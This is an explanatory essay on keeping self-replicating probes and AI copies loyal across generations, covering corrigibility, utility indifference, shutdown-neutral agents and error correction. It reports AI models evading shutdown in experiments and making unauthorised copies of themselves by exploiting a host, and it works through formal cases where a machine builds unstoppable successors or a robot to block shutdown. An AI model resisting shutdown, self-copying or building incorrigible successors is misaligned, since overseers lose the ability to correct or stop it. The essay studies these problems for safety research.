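# Keeping a self-replicating copy loyal to its creator

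## What a loyal copy is and why the question arises

A self-replicating machine can build working machines of its own kind, which can do the same. Suppose that a space agency sends one to a nearby star, where it mines the asteroids, sets up a factory and builds a batch of new machines, which fly on to other stars and repeat the process. In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, Barlow (2012) estimated that exploring the galaxy would take roughly a thousand generations. After that many generations, the agency or its heirs want every machine still to report and follow instructions, though the agency itself built only the first. Can a creator ensure that its machines will always do this, and can it do so while leaving them able to learn and improve?

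The question has come up in three settings, and space exploration is the oldest. The mathematician John von Neumann described self-replicating machines in 1948 and 1949. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* recounts how, some thirty years later, the astronomer Frank Tipler argued that humanity is alone, since an older civilisation would have sent out self-replicating probes and we see none. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that a prudent civilisation would never build them, because a mutation might turn the probes against their makers or let them reproduce without limit. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) sets out this fear and disputes it.

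The same question arises for an emulated mind, a software model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Nobody has made one, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers institutions that could store such minds, or artificial minds designed for the purpose, and consult them about new decisions for millions of years.

The only working examples are AI systems that build their successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer.

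### Copies, successors and lineages

The *creator* is the person, institution or machine that makes the first copy and wants its service. A *copy* is a duplicate of a mind or machine that is exact when it is made. Two copies then have different experiences and begin to diverge.

Software is easy to copy exactly but hardware is not, so a self-replicating machine can fail its creator without being disloyal. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) points out that a probe cuts, welds and solders with finite accuracy, so a slightly misshapen parent may build a worse-shaped child, and the line can decay until it stops reproducing "without a single bit being changed" in its computers.

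A *successor* is a new system that an agent builds or becomes and that differs from it, usually by being more capable. A *descendant* is any copy or successor, however many generations from the creator, and a *lineage* is one unbroken line of descendants, each made by the one before. Von Neumann's work implies that a machine above a certain threshold of complexity can produce descendants as complex as itself or more so, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

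Loyalty carries over less easily from people to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* treats perseverance as central to loyalty. A person stands by a friend or a country because the tie has become part of who that person is. A creator needs a copy to persevere, but the tie need not be part of the copy's identity. A copy is *loyal* if it has a lasting disposition to serve the creator's instructions or goals, even when disloyalty would go unnoticed. The last condition separates loyalty from obedience under supervision. A probe that follows orders only because its neighbours would otherwise destroy it may stop once it is a hundred light years from the nearest one.

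### What "evolve" can mean

A creator who wants the copies to evolve may want them to learn, picking up facts about their surroundings and getting better at their work. The creator may also want deliberate redesign, in which a copy drafts changed versions of itself, tests them and builds the best. An agent does both in pursuit of some aim.

Darwinian evolution requires no aim, only three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of them: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others (selection). When all three hold, traits that help reproduction tend to spread, whatever else they do. Selection therefore favors loyalty only if loyal copies reproduce more than the others.

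Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observed these conditions in very small language models. Each model had memorized a short program, its genome, which trains a new model when run. The parent wrote out the genome, and its copying errors were the mutations. In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring in each generation were exact copies, and all the others were sterile, because almost any error breaks working code. Hintze then added comments to the genome, which the computer doesn't run. An error that changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

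In longer runs, the trait under selection improved and the others drifted. Of 100 lines of stored facts, 26 mutated within 300 steps. This shows that copies can lose a trait even when the loss benefits no one. If nothing a copy does depends on its loyalty, the instructions that produce loyalty go unused, and errors in them can accumulate unnoticed.

Exact copying prevents this. A language model that copies the file holding its weights, the numbers set by training, makes perfect duplicates, and Hintze notes that such a lineage replicates without evolving. The line between replicating and evolving is less clear once descendants inherit what their parents learned. AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. A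 change in goals that a copy acquires while learning is then heritable variation, just as a copying error is.

Why not forbid all of it, and send out copies that never change? Lo and Zhao have a simple model that shows the price. Each member of a lineage takes one of two actions. In any generation only one action succeeds, and members who took the other leave no offspring. The lineage grows fastest when the share of members taking an action, *f*, equals the probability *p* that this action succeeds. For any other share, the loss in expected logarithmic growth per generation is

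*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If the first action succeeds 90% of the time, 90% of the lineage takes it, and each successful member leaves three offspring, the lineage grows about 2.2-fold in a typical generation (the geometric average). If the odds then change permanently to even, a lineage that moved to an even split would grow 1.5-fold every generation. One that keeps its 90% split loses 0.51 on the formula above, so its growth factor is only 60% as large, or 0.9. It therefore shrinks by a tenth in a typical generation and heads for extinction.

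The ways of catching up differ in speed. If learning closes half of the remaining gap in each generation, and descendants inherit the result, five generations close 97% of it. Selection among fixed behaviours is slower because better-suited members must first outbreed the others. With these numbers, members who start as one in a million need about 27 generations on average to draw level. If there are none at the start, they never appear, since the model leaves out mutation. Deliberate search among variants is faster than learning alone, provided the tests reward the right thing. The model counts offspring rather than useful work, so it bears on a copy's usefulness to its creator only to the extent that a copy that misjudges its surroundings also does its work badly. That seems a fair assumption for a probe that must find its own fuel and metals.

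Darwinian evolution is therefore the easiest thing for a creator to give up. *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* describes a simulation that discourages mutation because it is rarely welcome in manufacturing. An earlier version had allowed mutation for the sake of biologists. Learning is much harder to give up, although how much a copy needs depends on its job. Barlow expected his probes to make skilled decisions within narrow limits, such as identifying the material in an asteroid, and thought it might be wise to cap their intelligence. Over very long periods, a fixed copy is harder to justify. Forethought observes that an institution could remove most of the need for learning by halting technological and social progress, but might then be unable to leave the Earth before it becomes uninhabitable.

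### One loyal lineage or a loyal population

"Loyal for good" is ambiguous as well, and its two readings have very different requirements. Let *p* now stand for the probability that a loyal parent's descendant turns out disloyal, whether because of a fault in how it was made or something that happens during its working life. The probability that a single lineage is still loyal after 1,000 generations is (1 − *p*)^1,000. If *p* is 0.001, that is about 37%. If *p* is one in a million, it is 99.9%, which most creators would probably accept.

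However, a self-replicating machine leaves many lineages. If the whole programme makes 100 billion copies (Barlow's would need about four times as many), a failure rate of one in a million still produces about 100,000 disloyal copies.

| Chance of failure per copying | One lineage still loyal after 1,000 generations | Failures to expect in 100 billion copyings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 100 million |
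| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | practically certain | 0.01 |

To have a 99% chance of keeping one lineage loyal, the creator needs a failure rate of about one in 100,000. To have the same chance of never producing a disloyal copy anywhere, it needs a rate of one in 10 trillion, which is 100 million times stricter. Disloyal copies can also reproduce. If their descendants inherit the fault and reproduce at the ordinary rate, and the average copy is 500 generations from the creator, about 50 million of the 100 billion copies end up disloyal.

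Which standard applies depends on what a disloyal copy can do. If an explorer stops sending reports, its creator loses the data from one star system, or from a whole region if the explorer was supposed to send out probes of its own. A creator worried about that can tolerate a few failures and may be satisfied knowing that most lineages stay loyal. Sagan and Newman had in mind a probe that breeds without limit or attacks the homeworld, and a single such probe may be enough to cause the harm. Only the population standard is adequate for dangers of that kind.

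The standard is also nearly impossible to confirm by testing alone. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits the chance of finding rare catastrophic failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trial copyings without a failure. For a rate below one in 10 trillion, the number is about 30 trillion, far more than the copyings in the programme itself. Assurance at that level has to come from understanding how the copies work, or from safeguards that make individual failures matter less.

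The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent and that nothing repairs them, and neither assumption is likely to hold. Copies of one design share its faults, so a flaw in the first machine may surface in millions of descendants as soon as they meet the conditions that trigger it. Selection also favours the same fault repeatedly if it helps copies reproduce. In one of Hintze's experiments, with small models that copied and mutated their own weights, twelve separate populations arrived at the same two-character change, which switched off their mutation. It spread because a parent that never mutates has no broken offspring. A creator might welcome that change because it makes copying exact, but a change that removed a limit on reproduction could take over in the same way.

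Error checking can reduce the number of disloyal copies. Tipler proposed restrictions so deeply built in that any mutated probe would be stillborn, and *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* suggests that a simple checksum, a short number computed from data to detect accidental changes, might be enough. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) holds that reliable copying of the instructions prevents errors from building up over generations. If a check stops 999 of every 1,000 faulty copies before they start work, the 100,000 disloyal copies fall to 100, and a second, independent check of the same quality lowers the expected number to 0.1. But a checksum detects only changes to stored data. It would miss a change in goals that arises in use while the stored instructions stay intact, and it would also preserve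 a goal that the creator had chosen badly.

The creator must first choose what the copies should be loyal to. It must then copy that goal without error and find a way to prove or check that a successor keeps it. The goal may still drift as the copy learns, so the creator needs a way to detect drift and reset the copy. It must also keep any disloyal variants that arise from spreading. All of these safeguards make the copies less useful to some degree, and some may fail on copies too far away to supervise. The creator decides last whether to make the copy at all, because that decision depends on how well the earlier steps can work.

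## Choosing what the copy is to be loyal to

Suppose a machine runs a workshop and has a single goal, "that I survive and own the workshop". It needs help, so it makes an exact copy of itself. The copy's goal has the same wording, but "I" now means the copy. Both machines want to own the workshop, and only one can. The copy is an unusually dangerous rival because it starts out knowing all the creator's plans, passwords and weaknesses.

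The conflict comes from the goal, and more exact copying would not help because the copying was already perfect. A *self-referential goal* refers to its holder, so it picks out a different individual in each copy. If a machine with the goal "that the library be preserved" copies itself, both machines work toward the same outcome, because the goal refers to neither of them. Either would sacrifice itself to save the books. They may disagree about whether to mend the roof or the shelves first, but neither gains when the other fails.

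Human beings have goals of both kinds. Forethought notes that copies of an emulated person could conflict because each would pursue its own happiness, among other things. Two emulations of a museum director might cooperate well on the collection but still fight over the director's salary. A creator could perhaps edit the emulations to be more devoted to the main goal, or restrain them with strong institutions. Forethought expects designing a new AI system would give the creator more control over its goals.

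The simplest fix is to replace the pronoun in the goal with a name. The workshop owner gives its copy the goal "that machine number 1 survive and own the workshop". The copy then differs from its creator in one line, which makes it serve its creator instead of competing with it.

The wording of the goal matters again once the copy makes copies of its own. "Serve my maker" is also self-referential, so the first copy serves the creator, but the copy's copy serves the first copy. The creator's orders then reach the thousandth generation only if all 999 machines in between pass them on. A goal that names the creator ties every generation to it directly. But the name has to keep referring to one individual for as long as the lineage lasts, and the creator may die, change its mind or multiply in that time.

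### Three things a copy can serve

A copy can obey the creator's current instructions, so the creator needs to foresee little and can correct a mistake with a new order. But the creator has to stay alive, within reach and recognisable, and a copy that meets a situation its orders don't cover must either stop or guess.

The creator can instead give the copy a goal to pursue for its own sake, such as preserving the library, and fix that goal when making the copy. The copy can then work for centuries without hearing from anyone, but it is loyal to what the creator wrote down, including any mistakes. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that a machine pursuing one goal has a reason to stop its programmers from giving it another, because the change would score badly by its current goal. This holds even if the machine understands that they intended the other goal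 all along.

The third possibility is a stored interpreter. The creator saves a mind that knows what the creator wants, either an emulation of itself or an AI system that has discussed many borderline cases with it. When a copy meets a new dilemma, it starts the interpreter from its saved state, describes the situation and follows the ruling. Forethought tentatively favours this arrangement for complicated goals. It makes a copy's loyalty easier to check, because a supervisor need only establish that the copy can predict the interpreter's rulings reasonably well and wants to act on them. A copy that does not know what to do will ask the interpreter. Everyone can also coordinate around a single ruling, whereas machines that each hold the goal separately may interpret it differently and end up fighting.

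The drawback is that everything depends on the interpreter. Forethought proposes keeping several interpreters and settling their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. A ruling may also depend on how someone describes the case, so the institution could start many copies of the interpreter, give each a different summary and let them compare conclusions. These checks take time, and a question from a distant probe may take years just to arrive.

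### Four hard cases

The three arrangements come apart when something happens to the creator.

| | Current instructions | Fixed shared goal | Stored interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creator dies | The copy needs an heir to obey | The copy carries on | The copy carries on while the store survives |
| The creator changes its mind | The copy follows | The copy resists | The creator's earlier views prevail |
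| Someone impersonates the creator | The copy obeys the impostor | Orders have no effect, but lies may | The impostor must corrupt the interpreter or forge its rulings |
| The creator's copies disagree | The copy has several masters | The copy ignores the dispute | One ruling stands, if all accept the same interpreter |

Naming an heir only partly solves the problem of the creator's death, because heirs have views of their own. Forethought cites Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so rulers evidently lose control in many other ways. A creator that is itself software need not age and can keep copies of itself in many places, but those copies may end up disagreeing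 with each other.

The best argument for making a copy obedient is that its creator may change its mind. Forethought thinks it possible that almost nobody would build a permanent institution if they could not change its goal later. It describes an intermediate design in which only the decisions of certain people can change the institution's values. A creator could likewise tell its copies to treat the interpreter's rulings as final unless the creator amends them.

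An impostor can try to exploit any such exception. A password will keep out strangers, but not an exact copy of the creator, who remembers it. The secret therefore has to be stored somewhere that isn't copied, such as a sealed device that only the original holds. A copy with a fixed goal takes no orders from an impostor, but it may still believe a false report that the library is on fire. If the copies rely on an interpreter, anyone who corrupts it can steer them all at once. Having several interpreters also helps here, if an impostor then has to corrupt most of them.

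When the creator has copied itself and the copies disagree, an obedient machine needs a rule for choosing between them. Majority voting is a poor rule, because a copy that expects to lose can make more copies of itself and win. The machine could obey only the oldest copy, but that fails if the oldest copy dies or nobody can tell which it is. Or it could act only on orders that all the copies endorse, which is safe but may leave it idle for long periods. Disagreements between interpreters are easier to trace. If the interpreters all start from one saved state, their rulings can differ only because of what they learned afterwards or because of chance. If they still disagree, Forethought suggests choosing an option that is less than ideal but certainly not catastrophic.

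A sensible creator would probably combine the three. The copy might obey the living creator when the creator can prove its identity, consult the interpreter when the creator can't, and fall back on the fixed goal when the copy can reach neither. This works only if the copy and every machine it builds accept correction.

### Corrigibility and the rule about new agents

Soares and colleagues call a machine *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. Their definition has four parts. A corrigible machine tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any new agent it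 creates must also be corrigible.

For a self-replicating machine, the rule about new agents matters most, because without it an obedient first copy may build disobedient ones. If every machine follows the rule and no parent makes a mistake, a creator who makes one corrigible machine gets a corrigible population of any size. This is hard, because each parent has to know whether the machine it is building will accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the rule, but proves that no general procedure can verify the safety of an arbitrary agent after someone has hacked it. Checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible.

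Soares and colleagues use a small model to explain why a machine that accepts its own shutdown would build one that doesn't. The machine takes an action, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the machine acts again. *N*(*a*) is the score the machine expects for its normal work if it takes action *a* and nobody presses the button. *S*(*a*) is the score it expects if it takes action *a* and somebody does. *S*(*a*) is high when the machine and everything it has built halt safely.

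If shutdown scores lower than work, the machine has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutdown scores higher, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. *Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong introduced, removes both incentives by adding a correction whenever someone presses the button:

*f*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)

When someone presses the button, the machine shuts down and its total score is *S*(*a*) + *f*(*a*), which equals *N*(*a*). Its expected score is therefore the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by using resources to change the odds.

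Suppose the machine now starts a construction project and writes the software for the cranes and diggers. Software that responds to the shutdown button would take slightly longer to write, which would reduce normal work by one point, but machinery that doesn't respond to the button would be disastrous in a shutdown.

| Software for the machinery | *N* | *S* | Correction *f* | Total if someone presses the button |
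|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 100 | −1 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | 0 | +100 | 100 |

The machine chooses the software that ignores the button, however small the saving and however bad the disaster. The correction that makes it indifferent to shutdown also makes up in full for any loss from building something nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but leaves the machine acting as if it held false beliefs, which leads it into bad gambles.

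Soares and colleagues consider it unsatisfactory to penalize a machine for building others without shutdown buttons, because it still has a reason to look for harmful designs that the penalty doesn't cover. Telling it to preserve the shutdown mechanism above all else is no better, since it might then spend most of its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They leave open how much a machine should give up to keep its successors obedient.

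Later designs handle successors better. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with an incentive to protect the reward function that encodes its shutdown behaviour, and argues that its successors will therefore have that behaviour too. The claim depends on several formal conditions, some physical safeguards and an environment that does not defeat one of the agent's incentives. *Human Control* (2023) reports that a different technique, causal indifference, gives an agent reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building incorrigible subagents, but not to keep its human supervisor properly informed. It adds that a machine with utility indifference may be indifferent to whether the instructions it receives are correct. An impostor could easily exploit such a machine. *Human Control* also reports that, as of 2023, no algorithm had given a system the right incentives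 across all the plausible toy examples.

Another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is to have the machine learn what its creator wants and treat an order to stop as evidence that it is doing harm. Such a machine should build obedient successors because its creator wants them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that if the programmers misdescribe the range of things people might want, the machine can become confident in a wrong idea of what its creator wants. It may then fail every requirement for shutdown, including the one on subagents.

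### Machines that don't mind when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training machines to have no preference about when shutdown comes. Such a machine may prefer one life to another of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths. It behaves as though nothing it did could affect the chance of shutdown at any moment, so it won't sacrifice anything to resist. The paper concentrates on shutdown and sets aside the rule about new agents, which matters because the machine is neutral only about its own shutdown.

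Thornley's own example shows what can go wrong. A machine that earns money for its user is waiting for a coin toss that will decide whether it can earn another $3 or nothing more. If the $3 is available, people will probably shut the machine down before it can collect. The machine can build a robot before the toss that will block the shutdown in that case.

To decide whether to build the robot, the machine calculates its average earnings for each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. If shutdown comes early, it earns $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, it averages $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because a larger share of the long runs are profitable when it has the robot. So it builds the robot. Once the coin had landed, the same machine would not resist shutdown if resisting cost it anything.

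Thornley expects the problem to be small in practice, mainly because robots cost money. If the robot costs $1, the machine's two averages fall to $1 and $2.33. These add up to less than the $2 and $2.50 it gets without a robot, so it doesn't build one. On the same figures, though, a robot that costs less than about 42 cents is still worth building. A self-replicating machine builds other machines anyway, so making the next one resist shutdown might add very little to its costs.

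Thornley also argues that a neutral machine would take the route that needs the fewest resources, which will usually mean acting openly, so people could notice it and intervene. This is a good reply for a machine in a laboratory, but it gives little reassurance about a probe that nobody is watching.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such special training is worth the loss in performance. He compares the machine to his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine that cares about human preferences may likewise prefer to keep working and still stop on request, especially if it takes the request as a warning of catastrophe.

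Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models evaded shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad infers that clear requests with clear reasons may do much to reduce resistance. But the experiments tested whether models accept their own shutdown, which reveals little about what they would build. Thorstad also explicitly does not discuss the rule about new agents.

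In an online comment about subagents, Thornley concedes that a neutral machine will build them if doing so looks good enough for each possible moment of shutdown. He also points out that the easiest machine for an AI system to make is an exact copy of itself, which inherits the neutrality. Self-reference helps the creator here, because each copy is neutral about its own shutdown. To produce a copy that resists shutdown, the parent would have to change the copy's parameters without spoiling its abilities. That would probably mean training it, and the parent would then face the same problem its creator did, getting a new machine to do what it wants. The protection is strongest in a lineage that only copies itself, and weakens when parents build improved successors, because they then have to set up the training anyway.

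## Copying the goal without error

A lineage that only copies itself stays loyal if every copy receives exactly its parent's goal. When the goal is stored digitally, this is the easiest part of the creator's task. A stored bit is either 0 or 1, and a slightly weakened 1 still reads as a 1, so small disturbances don't add up over the generations. A larger disturbance can flip the bit, but a machine with some redundancy in its storage and computation can use *error correction* to find and repair random faults of this kind.

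How much the machine has to protect depends on where its goal is stored. An AI system that keeps its goal apart from the rest of its thinking might need to protect only a short text. A language model stores whatever goals it has somewhere among its weights rather than in a separate text, so the parent has to copy every weight. A model with 60 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up about a trillion bits.

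### Majority voting

Suppose each bit in a trillion-bit file has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping in every generation. If the machine stores only one copy of the file, about a billion bits flip in the first generation. After 1,000 generations, about 43% of the bits are wrong, close to the 50% expected in a random file.

Now suppose that the machine stores 13 versions. Before it builds a child, it compares them bit by bit, takes the majority value each time, and writes the result into all 13 of the child's versions. A bit comes out wrong only if at least seven of its 13 versions flip in the same generation. There are 1,716 ways to choose seven versions out of 13, so the probability is about

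1,716 × 0.001⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

A trillion bits over 1,000 generations give 10¹⁵ chances for a bit to be corrupted, so the creator should expect about 0.0017 faults. With 11 versions, six flips are enough to corrupt a bit, and the expected number of faults is about 0.46.

| Stored versions | Faults to expect in one lineage over 1,000 generations | Faults to expect in 100 billion copyings |
|---|---|---|
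| 3 | 3 billion | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 7 | 35,000 | 3.5 trillion |
| 11 | 0.46 | 46 million |
| 13 | 0.0017 | 170,000 |
| 19 | less than one in a billion | 0.009 |

Thirteen versions are enough for a creator who cares about one lineage, but one who can't tolerate a single faulty copy among 100 billion needs only six more. With 19 versions, about one copying in 10 trillion fails. No realistic amount of testing could confirm a rate that low, but the creator can calculate it from the hardware's fault rate, which is easy to measure.

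The machine has to repair the file in every generation. If the 13 versions went 1,000 generations without a vote, 43% of the bits in each would be wrong, and a vote at the end would still leave about 31% wrong.

Voting can also hide failing hardware. The file looks perfect as long as the votes keep correcting it, but if the hardware deteriorates until one bit in 100 flips per generation, the expected number of faults with 13 versions rises from 0.0017 to about 16,000. The machine should therefore count how often a version is outvoted, and replace its memory when the count starts to rise.

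Real hardware has an error rate much lower than one in 1,000. If a bit has a 15 in a trillion chance of flipping each day, five versions with a daily vote have about a 99.99% chance of keeping a petabyte (8,000 trillion bits) intact for a billion years. Three versions would leave about two million errors over the same period. Both figures assume that somebody replaces the hardware as it wears out.

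### Checksums and codes

Thirteenfold storage is wasteful, and other methods need less space. A checksum detects errors but can't repair them. The parent compares its file's checksum with the child's and copies the file again if they differ. With a well-designed 64-bit checksum, a random change goes unnoticed about once in 18 quintillion cases. But the parent needs an intact original to copy from, so a checksum works best alongside a method that can repair the original.

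An *error-correcting code* does both jobs by adding check bits that overlap. A simple one protects four bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with three check bits:

- *x* makes the number of ones among *a*, *b*, *d* and *x* even.
- *y* makes the number of ones among *a*, *c*, *d* and *y* even.
- *z* makes the number of ones among *b*, *c*, *d* and *z* even.

To check for errors, the machine counts the ones in each group again. If *a* has flipped, the counts are odd for the groups with *x* and *y* and even for the group with *z*. If *d* has flipped, all three counts are odd. Each of the seven bits produces a different pattern when it alone flips, so the machine can identify the flipped bit and flip it back. The code uses seven bits, while storing three copies of the four bits would use twelve.

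Longer codes do much better, and Claude Shannon's *noisy-channel theorem* of 1948 gives the limit. A channel is anything that carries information imperfectly, such as a radio link or a disk read years later. Every channel has a capacity, the amount of information that gets through per bit sent despite the noise. Shannon proved that if a sender stays below the capacity, there are codes that make the chance of error as small as the sender likes. The sender gets this reliability by encoding the message in longer blocks, without having to increase the share of check bits.

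If one bit in 1,000 flips, the capacity is about 0.989 bits per stored bit. In principle, the trillion-bit file therefore needs only about 1.2% more storage to get through a generation with an error rate as low as the creator wants, while storing 13 versions takes 1,200% more. The theorem doesn't show how to construct the codes, but Forethought notes that the best ones now come close to the limit.

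### Computing with parts that fail

The circuits that count the votes can fail too, as can those that work out what the goal requires in a particular case. Forethought cites von Neumann's 1952 lectures and a 1990 paper by Nicholas Pippenger for the solution. The machine splits a long computation into small parts, runs each part on several pieces of hardware, and passes the most common result to the next part.

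Adding hardware in this way reduces the error rate exponentially. To keep the overall risk constant, a computation of *w* steps therefore needs a number of duplicates proportional to log *w*. The total is then on the order of *w* log *w* operations. Increasing the steps from a million to a trillion only doubles the number of duplicates. The circuits that pick the most common result can also make mistakes, but a designer can arrange them so that these mistakes rarely affect much of the hardware at once.

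### The error threshold in biology

Genes are digital as well, since DNA has an alphabet of four letters, and yet living things mutate. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself to avoid dissolving into its own mutants. Let *L* be the length of the sequence that reproduces best, *q* the probability of copying each symbol correctly, and *s* the number of offspring this sequence leaves for each one that a mutant leaves. A copy is perfect with probability *q*^*L*, so the best sequence multiplies *s* × *q*^*L* times as fast as the mutants. It persists only if

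*q*^*L* > 1/*s*.

If *q* is 0.999 and the best sequence reproduces ten times as fast as the mutants, it can be at most about 2,300 symbols long. In a longer sequence, copying errors create mutants faster than selection can remove them, and the best sequence disappears even though it still reproduces the fastest. Reproducing 1,000 times as fast as the mutants would raise the limit only to about 6,900 symbols.

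At that fault rate, a trillion-bit file is far over the threshold without error correction. Voting among 13 versions raises the chance of a perfect copy to 99.9998%, so the file would need a reproductive advantage of only two parts in a million to persist.

A loyal copy may not have even that advantage, because loyalty doesn't help a machine reproduce. If loyal and disloyal copies reproduce equally fast, *s* is 1 and only perfect copying satisfies Eigen's condition. The share of perfect copies is then multiplied by *q*^*L* in every generation, but with 13 versions 99.8% of the copies are still perfect after 1,000 generations. A creator who needs only a limited number of generations can therefore make the copying accurate enough. Accuracy may not be enough if disloyal copies reproduce faster, because even a few of them can then outnumber the loyal ones.

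Tipler thought that designers should be able to protect their machines from mutation at least as well as evolution protects organisms. He reasoned that evolution developed many defences against malignant mutations without any foresight, and that engineers already build safeguards against corrupted data into electronic systems. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), who summarise this argument in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, agree that the danger of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

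However, they reject the comforting comparison between the number of times probes would replicate and the number of cell divisions in a human body. A probe probably has many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software, so one replication has many more opportunities for error than one cell division. Their simulation can't show how serious the danger is, because they assume that every probe is a perfect copy of its parent.

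### Would a line of probes wear out?

Lengths and angles vary continuously, so a slightly bent arm doesn't count as straight, whereas a weakened digital 1 still counts as a 1. Axel Kowald, a researcher at Newcastle University's Institute for Ageing, builds on this difference in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (*Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, 2015). He argues that no alien probe has reached the solar system because lineages of probes wear out before they get far from home.

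The idea comes from a theory about cells that Leslie Orgel published in 1963. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, themselves contain proteins, so ribosomes build the next ribosomes. A faulty ribosome makes more mistakes, and some of them end up in its successors. Let *e* be the share of a machine's parts that are faulty, and suppose that each faulty part causes *a* faulty parts in the child, while new accidents spoil a further share *b*. The child's share of faulty parts is then

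*ae* + *b*.

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1%, the share of faulty parts rises to 2% and stays there. If *a* is 1.1 instead, the faults multiply, and a line that starts out perfect has no working parts left after 26 generations. Biologists call this runaway growth in faults an *error catastrophe*. Kowald reports that living cells normally copy accurately enough to avoid it.

He illustrates the runaway case with a toy model in which each generation of probes loses 5% of its function, so a fraction 0.95^*n* is left after *n* generations. Worn probes take longer to copy themselves, and below 10% function they can't copy themselves at all. The first copying takes 500 years and the fortieth about 15,000. With stars five light years apart, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They fall below the 10% limit after 45 generations, so they never get beyond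 225 light years from home.

The 5% is an assumption, and the model breaks down at any constant rate of loss. Kowald acknowledges that a civilisation could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, just as cells do, but argues that nobody would want to. Precise manufacturing requires extra equipment and rejects more parts, which slows each copying. Even without errors, probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, and he guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most. Builders who hope to see results will therefore choose faster probes that eventually fail.

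Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, replies in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that several layers of error-correcting codes would prevent errors from accumulating catastrophically. The codes address Eigen's problem better than Kowald's, because Kowald's probes fail even though their stored plans remain perfect. Ellery also suggests maintaining manufacturing quality through precise measurement and calibration, which does address Kowald's problem.

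Calibration keeps errors from accumulating in hardware, as rounding to 0 or 1 does in data. For example, if each machine copies its parent's ruler with a random error of 0.1%, the ruler is typically off by about 3% after 1,000 generations. If each machine instead checks its ruler against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same in every star system, the error is still 0.1% in the thousandth generation. In the formula, calibration reduces *a*, the damage that a parent's faults do to its child. But the measuring instruments are also hardware, and the machine has to build them well enough to detect their own faults.

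Kowald and Ellery agree that a lasting line of probes is physically possible, but they differ over whether its designer would make the copying accurate enough. Kowald assumes that no designer would. That assumption is weak for a creator who wants permanent service, because such a creator has a reason to invest in accuracy that Kowald's impatient builders lack. It's weaker still if the creator is an institution or an AI system that expects to be around in 40,000 years. Kowald's argument also requires every civilisation in the galaxy to make the same choice, because one exception could fill the galaxy with probes.

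If a creator chose the cheaper probe, the probe's lineage would die out, though not necessarily because the copies became disloyal. Disloyalty is a risk in the generations before that, when the machines can still reproduce but may no longer carry out their instructions correctly.

### What error correction can't repair

The voting calculations all assume that faults strike each version independently. As Forethought points out, a meteor that hits a computer damages every bit in it, and no arrangement of the data inside it would help. If each generation has a one in 10,000 chance of an event that corrupts most of the 13 versions at once, the chance of at least one such event in 1,000 generations is about 10%. That is far greater than the risk from independent faults, and adding a hundred more versions in the same place would not reduce it.

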